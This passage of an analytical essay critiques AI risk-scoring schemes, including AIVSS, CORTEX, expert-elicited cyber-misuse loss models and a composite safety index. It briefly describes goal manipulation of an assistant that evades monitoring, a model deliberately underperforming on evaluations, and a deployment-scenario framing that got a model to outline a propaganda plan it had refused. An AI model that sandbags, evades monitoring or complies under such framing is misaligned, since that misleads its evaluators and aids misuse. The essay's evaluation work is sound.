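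OWASP argues that the same flaw can be worse in an agent. Its example is SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query. In a passive reporting tool the flaw is dangerous, but an agent might read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor. To account for this, an assessor rates ten amplification factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full):

- acting without human approval
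- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that nobody can trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- ability to take on different identities or permissions
- interaction with other agents
- ability to modify itself

The full equation, with the final result rounded to one decimal place, is

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

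B is the CVSS base score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T is a threat multiplier, equal to 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is the mitigation factor, equal to 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation, and 0.67 for strong mitigation. The factors raise the score part of the way from the base score to 10, and partial or strong mitigation scales down the result.

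One of OWASP's ten worked examples resembles the hospital's problem. An attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, and the monitoring doesn't notice. The attack is difficult and the direct damage is small, so the base score is only 2.1. The assistant has no relevant tools, other identities or partner agents, and its autonomy is partial, but the other six factors are full. F is therefore 6.5, and with T at 0.97 and no mitigation,

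AIVSS = 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08, or 7.1

The flaw's rating rises from "Low" to "High". OWASP concludes that the organisation should restrict the agent, because patching the flaw without restricting the agent would barely lower the score. The equation supports this. If the hospital had a nurse approve every answer, removed the memory and locked the configuration, F would fall to 4 and the total score to 5.2. Reducing the base score from 2.1 to 1.0 without these changes would lower the total only to 6.7.

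But this result reflects the equation more than the effect of patching. With the same factors, a base score of zero would still give 6.3, because the equation adds the factors to the base score. OWASP describes them as multiplying the base score's effect, which would leave a score of zero at zero. Restricting the agent may well be good advice, but the hospital shouldn't treat the arithmetic as evidence for it.

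Oddly, strong mitigation also lowers the maximum score from 10 to 6.7, which is "Medium", so an assessor who accepts that the mitigations are strong rules out "High" and "Critical" for every possible flaw. OWASP chose a factor of 0.67 because it believes no safeguard removes all the residual risk, and it calls the value provisional until organisations report how well mitigations work. It also tells assessors to use 1 unless they can demonstrate effective safeguards, which is a sensible default. However, a nurse's approval might still be counted twice, as both lower autonomy and mitigation.

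### CORTEX: five context terms

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 groups of AI hazards, including prompt injection, leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. Each group gets a likelihood L from 0 to 5, mostly from how often it appears in a public database of AI incidents, and an impact I from 1 to 5. Their first step is

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

which turns the product of likelihood and impact into a number between 0 and 0.95. They then add five context terms, each between 0 and 1:

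CORTEX score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the people and setting, G is the level of governance or regulation, T is technical exposure (T means something different in AIVSS), E is exposure through the deployment environment, and R is residual risk. For a general-purpose chatbot, the default values are, in that order, 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. A diagnostic assistant in healthcare gets 0.90, 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.80.

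In Muhammad and colleagues' formula, the first step amplifies low-risk combinations more than high-risk ones, although they say it does the opposite. Raising L × I from 3 to 6 increases U by 0.211, while raising it from 20 to 25 increases U by only 0.041, so differences between the worst hazards shrink.

The governance term is also confusing. It is high for systems that the law regulates strictly, which makes some sense because strict regulation suggests that more is at stake. But it is also high for organisations with thorough, externally audited management of their AI, so a hospital that improved its audits could raise its risk score. The residual-risk term, R, has a similar problem. In discussing their results, Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised some scores by 0.02 to 0.03, but under their formula that change lowers every score by 0.0075.

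### When every hazard gets the same modifier

For their main table, Muhammad and colleagues apply the chatbot's five context values to all 29 hazards. Together these terms add 0.4375 to every score. Adding the same number to every score can't change the order of the hazards, and neither can multiplying every score by the same positive number.

Four of the hazards show how use changes a score. Model extraction is copying a model by querying it, memorisation is a model reproducing its training data, and interface-induced overtrust is people trusting a system too much because of its design. The scores in the healthcare column follow from the published default values, though Muhammad and colleagues don't print the scores themselves.

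| Hazard | L × I | U | General chatbot | Healthcare diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 25 | 0.950 | 0.770 | 0.895 |
| Model extraction | 6 | 0.513 | 0.617 | 0.742 |
| Memorisation | 3 | 0.302 | 0.543 | 0.668 |
| Interface-induced overtrust | 0 | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.563 |

Before the context terms are added, model extraction scores 0.211 higher than memorisation. Afterwards the gap is 0.074 in both deployments, because U counts for only 35% of the total. The context terms bring the two scores closer together without adding any information about which hazard is worse.

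The way a system is used can change a hazard's label. CORTEX labels scores of 0.70 or more "High" and 0.85 or more "Critical". No hazard can be critical in the general chatbot, where the highest possible score is 0.770. In healthcare, every score is 0.125 higher than in the general chatbot, and eight of the 29 hazards become critical. This difference could help someone decide which deployments to inspect first, but it depends on a judgement about how much context matters compared with the hazard itself. For example, memorisation in healthcare scores 0.668 and insecure software interfaces in a general chatbot score 0.669, but nobody has shown that the two are equally risky.

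A nurse may approve the chatbot's drafts because they look authoritative. This overtrust, in the bottom row of the table, may be one of the hospital's main hazards. It has a likelihood of 0, so CORTEX ranks it joint last in every deployment that uses shared modifiers. It still scores 0.563, or "Moderate", in healthcare, even though an event that never happened would carry no risk. A likelihood of 0 doesn't mean that overtrust never happens, since Muhammad and colleagues count two such incidents. The likelihood comes from incident reports about all kinds of AI, and overtrust is hard to recognise in a report.

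Even the gap between memorisation and model extraction has a weak basis. Memorisation has 10 recorded incidents and a likelihood of 1. Model extraction has 12 and a likelihood of 2, but two other groups with 12 incidents have a likelihood of 1. If model extraction had a likelihood of 1, it would tie with memorisation. Muhammad and colleagues adjust their scores using outside sources, which may explain the difference. The incident counts in their table add up to only 624, although they say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to a group.

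Modifiers *can* reorder hazards if each hazard has its own values. The hospital might have good safeguards against one hazard and none against another. CORTEX allows for this in principle, since its technical term is supposed to depend on the hazard, but the small weights limit the effect. Varying R across its default range for general-purpose AI, from 0.4 to 0.7, moves a score by 0.045, which isn't enough to reverse the order of memorisation and model extraction.

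The same reasoning applies to AIVSS. If all the flaws in one agent had the same factors, threat multiplier and mitigation, a flaw with a higher CVSS score could never rank below one with a lower score. (With every factor at its maximum and attackers active, they would all tie.) OWASP rates the factors separately for each flaw and says that this can significantly reshuffle the order, but in its ten examples only one pair with different base scores changes places. An impersonation flaw goes from 7.4 to 9.3, and a cascading failure across several agents goes from 7.1 to 9.4. Both end up "Critical", and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent.

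The larger effect is that AIVSS scores cluster at the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of the ten examples critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. These examples assume no effective mitigation, so a well-protected agent would score lower. Still, the original CVSS scores would have been more useful to a security team deciding what to fix first.

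### Arithmetic on ordinal scales

The inputs to these formulas are often numbers assigned to ordinal levels such as low, medium and high. Other numbers in the same order would be equally valid, but multiplying them can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose the hospital rates dangerous advice about doses as low in likelihood and high in severity, and wrong appointment times as medium in both.

| Numbers for low, medium and high | Dangerous dose | Wrong appointment time |
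|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The hospital would fix the appointment times first under one set of numbers and the dose advice first under the other, even though the chatbot is the same and both sets preserve the order of the levels. Multiplying the numbers ranks two hazards reliably only when one hazard is at least as high as the other on both scales and higher on at least one.

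In CORTEX, which of two risks ranks higher can depend on the number assigned to each level of impact. Model extraction has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, which multiply to 6. Breaches of data-protection rules have a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, which multiply to 5. If the top level of impact were worth 7 instead of 5, the breaches would rank higher. A ratio of 7 to 3 isn't unreasonable, since the top level also covers physical harm and the third level covers hallucinations.

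The objection doesn't apply to quantities with real units. Multiplying a probability by a loss in dollars is meaningful because doubling either one doubles the expected loss. The objection is also less serious if designers have good reasons for the distances between levels, which Yu and colleagues tried to provide by having experts space out the levels of a clinical scale.

OWASP warns that the difference between 5 and 6 need not match the difference between 9 and 10 in real harm or financial loss. It tells users not to average scores across findings and asks them to rely on the severity bands instead of decimals. It is also developing a decision-tree method for prioritising fixes to use alongside the scores. The bands are a reasonable precaution, but they put flaws scored 7.0 and 8.9 in the same category and flaws scored 6.8 and 7.2 in different ones.

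The warning covers what users do with the finished score. The equation itself adds up ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the result, so the score also depends on the choice of 0.5 for "partial". The cascading failure has four partial ratings and the impersonation flaw has one. If "partial" were worth 0.25, the cascading failure would score 9.1 and the impersonation flaw 9.2, and the only change of order in OWASP's examples would disappear.

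### Validation against outcomes

There seems to be no published test of whether higher scores under any of these schemes correspond to more harm. The closest thing for AIVSS is a December 2025 survey in which OWASP asked contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. They put access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal, but the respondents had worked on the project, and their answers are opinions about severity. The ranking also doesn't match the worked examples very well, since goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten there. But each example describes only one scenario, and a worse case of goal manipulation could score much higher, so the ranking and the examples don't directly contradict each other.

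Muhammad and colleagues randomly varied CORTEX's inputs in simulations and recalculated the scores. The results show how much the scores change with the inputs, but contain no information about real harm. The team acknowledges that incident databases miss many events and favour some regions and sectors, and that its impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgement. Credo AI gives written reasons for its relevance weights that buyers can read and dispute, but even plausible reasons aren't evidence that buyers who follow the scores have fewer failures.

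A proper test would be simple but slow. Researchers could score a few hundred deployments before launch, record incidents in the same way at each for a year, and check whether the scores predicted them. For AIVSS, they should also compare the results with those of CVSS alone to see whether the ten factors improve the prediction. For CORTEX, they could calculate likelihoods from incidents up to a certain date and test them on later ones, although gaps in reporting would affect both sets of incidents.

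Reweighting by use is much easier to check, because a single organisation can count the failures it predicts. If the clinic expects failures in 8.2% of conversations but its reviewers find them in 12%, it can find where the estimate went wrong by comparing the actual share of medical requests with the assumed 80%, and the failure rate in each category with the benchmark's.

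## Can a score estimate expected harm?

CORTEX gives discriminatory outcomes in healthcare diagnosis a score of 0.895, but nobody can convert that into a number of misdiagnosed patients. A risk model can produce such a number by setting out a chain of events leading to harm and assigning a probability or quantity to each step. Its result has a unit, such as dollars or casualties a year.

An estimate with a unit, such as dollars per year, has two uses that an index score of 67 doesn't. A company can compare the expected loss with the price of a safeguard, and it can check the estimate against what happens. If a model predicts losses of $10 million a year and the actual losses are $200 million year after year, the estimate was wrong.

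Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, describe six steps for building such a model. Members of the group have also tried the approach in two studies of cyberattacks.

### A small example

Suppose 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage:

expected loss = attackers × attempts × success rate × damage per success

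= 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year

If help from AI raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss is $16 million. The $6 million increase over the expected loss without AI is called uplift.

The 8% is an estimate, though. If experts put the success rate anywhere from 5% to 15%, the expected loss is between $10 million and $30 million, and the uplift is between zero and $20 million. Reporting only "$6 million" would hide that AI could make no difference or could triple the expected loss.

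The example also assumes that every attacker can use the AI freely. If safeguards kept 70% of them from getting any help, the uplift would fall from $6 million to $1.8 million. The SaferAI group leaves this factor out of its cyber models because determined attackers can currently bypass most safeguards. Its estimates therefore describe the risk from a model whose safeguards have failed, which can be much higher than the residual risk.

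### Scenarios, parameters and a baseline

The first step is to choose scenarios. In cyber offence, a scenario combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues give example lists that allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are plausible, have happened before, and would benefit from AI. For instance, they drop scenarios in which amateurs attack well-guarded defence targets.

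The second step breaks each scenario into parameters. For deliberate misuse there are four: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Actors and attempts are separate because AI can affect them differently. It might draw new people into crime, or let existing criminals work faster.

The probability of success needs further splitting. The cyber models use MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. If an attack needs every step, its probability of success is a product:

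P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

If an attacker can complete a step by either of two independent routes, A and B, and can try both, the probability of completing it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

An attack's chance of success is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the least likely step leaves the most room to raise it. In a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the baseline probabilities include 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network, 80% for disabling the victim's systems and 30% for getting paid. The chance of completing all four is about 11%, before counting the steps needed to get in. An AI that made movement through the network certain would raise the total by 54%. Doubling the share of victims who pay would double the total, but payment depends mostly on things that better code can't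 change, such as whether the victim has backups.

Splitting a step into smaller ones makes it easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but can leave out routes that nobody listed. An expert who estimates the chance that a government's hackers "get in somehow" allows for those routes without naming them. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can reasonably estimate the step.

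In the third step, modellers estimate the baseline, the risk without AI, from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. An expert then reviews the numbers. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the group sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and he may be more careful than other reviewers.

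### Which benchmarks can serve as indicators

The fourth step looks for measurable signs of how much an AI system could help. Experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI would be more direct evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Murray and colleagues mainly use benchmarks, and they have three basic criteria:

- The best models still score well below the maximum, so the benchmark can tell models apart.
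- Researchers accept it as a meaningful measure, which the group judges from citations and use on leaderboards.
- Its tasks resemble the step in the risk model, in the opinion of experts in the field.

They add three conditions, which later studies could relax, to keep the work manageable. No other AI system should mark the results, because changing the marker would make old results incomparable with new ones. The tasks should be realistic and self-contained, unlike a long list of multiple-choice questions. The tasks should also have a clear order of difficulty, so that if a model solves a hard task, evaluators can assume it would solve all the easier ones.

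Few benchmarks meet these criteria. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the larger of the two applied studies, considered 24 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access, although one of the study's scenarios is about phishing.

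The difficulty ranking also fits real models badly. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, but BountyBench has no comparable measure, so the group had a language model rank its 47 tasks by difficulty. The best system with published results had found five of the vulnerabilities, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The group placed this system at 14 on the scale because those ranks add up to 113, and 14 is the highest rank for which the sum of all ranks from 1 up to it stays within that total (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105).

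In the risk model, the system can therefore solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. In fact, it failed 12 of those tasks, and three of the five it solved were harder. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and the example suggests that a single point on a difficulty scale describes the system's abilities poorly.

### Asking experts what a test result means

No data connect an AI system's ability to solve puzzles with attackers' success at crimes, so experts estimate the connection in the fifth step. For each parameter, they imagine an AI system that reliably solves a certain task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate the parameter for attackers who have that system. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers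 and can revise them.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports an early pilot that focused on one step of an attack on a large American company, developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that a criminal group would have a 25% chance of success without AI. Experts then estimated how that chance would change as AI solved harder puzzles from Cybench.

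The group invited 20 experts, and seven completed the exercise. It then excluded two who had misunderstood the question, leaving five people's answers for the three hardest tasks. The experts had worked in two separate discussion groups, whose final answers were:

| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
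| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the answers as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. For the hardest puzzle, the five answers average about 58%, but they split into two groups, with none between 38% and 70%. If the other parameters stayed the same, raising the chance of success from 25% to 38% would increase the expected loss by about half, and raising it to 75% would triple the loss.

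Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated while real malware development is messy, so success at puzzles is weak evidence of success at developing malware. Both arguments are reasonable. The pilot can't show how far the experts disagreed from the start and how far each group reached a shared view through discussion, though one member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network.

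Some of the spread may come from the design. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, and some said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed their estimates up. The scenario also didn't specify how strong the victim's defences were or how long the criminals had, and the experts asked about both. But more time and a clearer scenario wouldn't settle whether puzzles are good evidence about malware. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and that researchers should test something closer to the real task.

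### Simulating the uncertainty and adding up the scenarios

In the sixth step, a computer combines the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a distribution of possible losses. The modellers turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use one called PERT, whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

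The computer then draws one value for every parameter, calculates the expected loss, and repeats this many times. This is called Monte Carlo simulation.

In the small example, suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, and the success rate is independently equally likely to be anything from 5% to 15%. The average loss is $20 million. Losses can range from $5 million to $45 million, but 90% of draws fall between about $8.5 million and $36 million, because the two parameters are rarely extreme at the same time.

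The number of attackers and their success rate may not be independent, however, because a crime that succeeds more often should attract more criminals. If the two always rose and fell together, the 90% range would widen to roughly $6 million to $42 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link. But they draw all the parameters in each run from the same expert, which captures part of the link if experts who expect more attackers also expect them to succeed more often.

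The simulation also treats the benchmark result as exact, although sampling and marking introduce errors. If testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, every parameter that depends on the benchmark would probably be too low, and the range would not reflect this error.

Expected losses from different scenarios can be added, even if the scenarios influence each other, as long as no damage is counted twice. For example, one of the cyber scenarios covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and it already includes the damage from ransomware attacks by the buyers. Adding a separate scenario for ransomware attacks that use bought passwords would count that damage twice. Murray and colleagues don't give a total for all cyberattacks because they had to define each scenario narrowly to be able to estimate it.

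### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

The study's nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading nation's cyber unit. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies, the group approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of the model's ten parameters at each of five levels of benchmark difficulty. Because this takes weeks or months, the other eight scenarios rely on five simulated experts, which were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as, for example, a malware specialist or a threat analyst.

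The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should arguably give a wider range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range was 0.38 on average, but 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another. For one parameter, an expert estimated that attackers with AI would do only a third as well as attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

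On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each half as large, the expected loss would be an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates imply a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. In the simulations that use the human answers, the mean loss is higher than at least three quarters of the draws, so it depends heavily on a minority of very high values.

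The study compares three levels of AI: none, the best available in October 2025, and a system that solves every task in both benchmarks. Expected losses rise in seven of the nine scenarios at the October 2025 level, and they rise further at the highest level. Stronger models have appeared since October 2025. No single parameter explains the increase across scenarios, and more skilled attackers don't consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

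The largest increase at the October 2025 level is in phishing, the scenario for which the benchmarks are least relevant. The simulated experts justified it by saying that existing models write good personalised emails. That is probably true, but they drew on what they already knew about AI models, not on the benchmark puzzles. The benchmark therefore contributes little to the phishing estimate, although the estimate is supposed to depend on it.

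In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appears to *reduce* the expected loss. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts predicted that the tools of the time would sometimes mislead or slow down attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, if the most likely number of attackers is 10, the PERT mean is 16.7 with a range from 0 to 60, but 10 with a range from 5 to 15. The expected loss would fall by 40% even though the most likely number stayed the same. So part of the apparent benefit of AI comes from how the simulated experts express uncertainty, and the same effect may be hiding some of the increase in the other scenarios.

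### What the estimates leave out, and what people can check

The nine scenarios leave out many possible attacks. The selection favours kinds of attack that have happened before, so it would miss an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues argue that such new attacks will probably be a small part of the risk over 12 months. That may be right for a single year, but new kinds of attack are one of the main reasons to worry about AI. The models also don't account for improved defences, so their estimates could be too high.

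The method also depends on experts who may know a great deal about ransomware but have no track record of converting puzzle results into losses. Nobody has yet compared such estimates with what happened afterwards. Discussion can remove misunderstandings and averaging can reduce individual errors, but neither helps if all the experts share the same mistaken idea of what the puzzles measure. The similarity between human and simulated probabilities isn't much reassurance, since both could be wrong.

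The indicators also become less useful as models improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of a subset of 37 tasks. Once a model solves every task, any stronger successor will get the same risk estimate, even if it could help an attacker much more. The group would then need a harder benchmark and a new round of estimates.

A figure in dollars can also seem more precise than it is. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean ten attacks that cost $1 million each, or a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The simulated range doesn't distinguish between these, because the experts estimate averages and their uncertainty about those averages, not how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risks in which rare disasters cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those risks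 separately.

The argument for these estimates is that a reader can find the doubtful assumptions and replace them. The ransomware baseline, for example, starts from about 700 criminal affiliates who rent ransomware from its developers, roughly a third of them assumed to be groups of about ten people. Once this is narrowed to the attack in question, the most likely number of groups is 10, with a range from 1 to 40. These are rough guesses, but a police force with better records could correct them, and the expected loss would change in proportion. By contrast, no records could show that governance should count for 20% of a CORTEX score instead of 15%.

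This is a good argument for building risk models, but it doesn't make the current numbers accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using them to compare risks, for example to decide which deserve attention first. Even these comparisons need care, because the narrower ranges helped turn an increase into a decrease in some scenarios, and only one scenario has estimates from human experts.

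Real outcomes could eventually show whether the estimates are accurate. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI solves all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. It would still be hard to interpret, because AI and criminal tactics would both be changing in the meantime. A cleaner test, which the researchers hope to take part in, is to publish predictions before an experiment in which some people attempt a step of an attack with AI and others without it. If the experts predict that AI will raise the success rate from 25% to 60% and it rises only to 30%, the researchers will know which estimate to revise.

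## How far does the aggregation rule change the ranking?

Most published AI risk scores have no common unit, such as dollars, for adding up losses, so their designers have to choose an aggregation rule, and a different reasonable choice might rank the systems differently. Outsiders can check how much the ranking changes if the designers publish enough of the underlying results. Emmerson and colleagues published enough for this check in September 2026 with their composite index, the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index.

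The index's dashboard lets users switch between an average and a worst-case score. Switching to the worst case lowers every model's score considerably but hardly changes the ranking. Less visible choices, such as which versions of a prompt to include and how to weight them, change the ranking more.

### How the index works

The index rates 18 models on 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks, in four categories that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic risks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model, whereas in NIST's CoRIx a higher score means more risk.

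Each model first answers the benchmark items as published. These answers don't count towards the score, because the benchmarks are public and may have been in the model's training data. The model then gets four rewritten versions. Hermes 4 70B, a language model, paraphrases the request and changes its register, for example from formal to casual. A template turns the request into a question about how one would carry it out, and a follow-up message prompts the model under test to reconsider its answer. For the fifth version, Hermes puts the request into a simulated deployment, with a job for the model, invented documents and a conversation history.

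The scenarios can make a large difference. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a bare request to build an AI for propaganda against feminist movements. When the same request came from the "lead strategist" of a consulting firm, with a meeting transcript attached, the model outlined a plan.

A model's average score is the mean of its score on the rewritten prompts and its score in the scenarios. For the worst-case score, the index takes the model's lowest score on each item across all the versions that count, then averages these minimums.

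### Average against worst case

Models score 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average. Claude Sonnet 5 drops the least, from 87.9 to 73.1. Almost every model will drop somewhat, because the worst-case score equals the average only if a model scores the same on every version of every item. The size of the drop is therefore useful mainly for comparing models.

Three models tie at about 72 on average but differ considerably in the worst case. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 50.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scores 49.3, but Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scores only 35.8. Llama's bad responses are spread over many more items, so it answers at least one version of a typical item poorly.

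Eighteen models form 153 pairs. Only five pairs change places:

| Ahead on average | Ahead in the worst case | Lead on average | Lead in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-oss-120b | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GLM 5 | Grok 4.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | Grok 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 31B | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.7 Flash | 0.1 | 13.5 |

The first three swaps may not mean much, because the leads involved are so small. The other two are more interesting, because a buyer who saw only the averages would think the three models were equivalent. Still, no model moves more than two places, and the top three and bottom five keep their positions.

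### What the worst-case rule measures

Suppose a model fails each of five versions of an item 10% of the time, independently. The chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A second model always fails on one item in ten and never fails on the others. Both models average 90, but under worst-case scoring, where an item counts only if the model passes all five versions, the first scores 59 and the second still scores 90.

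The first model isn't obviously more dangerous. A hospital patient who asks one question, drawn at random from the test, faces a 10% chance of a bad answer from either model. Someone who wants forbidden information and can keep trying will eventually get it from the first model on any topic, while the second will give it at once on a tenth of the topics and never on the rest. If that tenth includes nerve agents, the second model may well be worse.

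The worst-case score also depends on how many versions the testers write. The first model would fail at least one of ten versions 65% of the time and at least one of twenty 88% of the time, but its average wouldn't change. Worst-case scores from two indices therefore aren't comparable if the indices use different numbers of versions, even if they use the same items.

It is hard to say how much of Llama 3.1 8B's fall comes from random variation. If every item were equally difficult and every response either passed or failed, independent failures would give Llama a worst-case score of about 20 and Gemma about 25. Both actual scores are higher, so the models tend to fail repeatedly on the same items, Gemma more so. But random failures would also produce this pattern if some items were harder than others. Giving a model the same wording several times would help settle this, but Emmerson and colleagues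 don't report doing so. If five identical prompts lowered the worst-case score as much as five different ones, the wording would have little to do with the fall.

Rewriting sometimes changes the harm an item tests. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For harmful manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and half of the changes of register did, though the rater saw just eight of each. An altered version that draws the worst response determines the item's whole score under the worst-case rule, but only part of it under an average.

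Despite these objections, the rule suits a developer who expects determined attackers, and a large fall is a good reason to read the transcripts. It suits the hospital's committee less well if the committee is mainly worried about how often ordinary patients get bad answers.

### Choices that change the order more

The average gives the original scenarios half the weight and the four rewritten versions together the other half. Weighting all five versions equally would be just as natural, and it would break the tie at 72. Assuming that the four rewritten versions count equally within their half of the current average, Qwen would score 77.1, Gemma 76.1 and Llama 3.1 8B 72.5. Llama would then rank last of the three, as it does under the worst-case rule, even though equal weighting uses no minimums.

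The published scores allow several such comparisons. Each row below shows how many of the 153 pairs would change places if the index replaced its average with something else. (Emmerson and colleagues don't report these counts, apart from showing that the worst-case view can change the order.)

| Replacement for the average | Pairs that change places |
|---|---|
| Scenarios only | 1 |
| Worst response to each item | 5 |
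| All five versions counted equally | 8 |
| Rewritten prompts only | 18 |
| Original prompts only | 19 |

The ranking on the original prompts differs from the published ranking far more than the worst-case ranking does. Qwen comes fifth on the original prompts, 1.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but thirteenth in the scenarios, 24 points behind it.

Ranking the models by the scenarios alone changes the order of only one pair, so the rewritten prompts have almost no effect on the ranking even though they have half the weight. Scores range from 38 to 93 in the scenarios and from 51 to 87 on the rewritten prompts. When an index averages two sets of results with equal weights, the set with larger differences between models tends to decide the order.

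### Should a weak model count as safer?

The dashboard also has a slider for capability. It combines a model's safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, which comes from a general index by the company Artificial Analysis:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses the weight *w*. The score depends only on safety when *w* is 0 and only on capability when *w* is 1, in which case the least capable model gets the highest score. For values in between, the formula is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the two parts instead of adding them.

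Suppose a weak model scores 50 on safety and 20 on capability, and a strong model scores 80 on safety and 50 on capability.

| Weight on capability | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.25 | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| 0.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 0.75 | 71.1 | 56.2 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 50.0 |

The two models tie when the weight is 0.5; one ranks higher below that value and the other ranks higher above it. No experiment can determine the right weight, because it represents how much safety someone would give up for a less capable model.

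There is a good case for taking capability into account. A model that complies with requests for malware but produces code that doesn't run is less useful to a criminal than one that complies less often but produces working code. Murray and colleagues' risk models of cyberattacks are based on this idea, although they measure skill at the relevant tasks rather than general capability.

However, some of the index's benchmarks already account for capability. CySecBench gives the worst mark to a complete answer with working code, and SOSBench, which covers weapons, marks a model down if its answer leaves the user more capable than general knowledge would. With the slider above zero, a model that tries to help an attacker and fails is credited twice for its low capability. Low capability also doesn't reduce every risk. A model can write propaganda without being highly capable, and a less capable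 hospital chatbot is probably more likely to get a dose wrong.

The formula itself is questionable too. A model with a perfect safety score of 100 and a capability of 60 also gets 63.2 at a weight of 0.5. It has never given a harmful response in the tests, yet it ties with a model that scores 50 for safety. If capability matters because it makes harmful behaviour more damaging, it would make more sense to multiply the two:

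risk = (100 − s) × c

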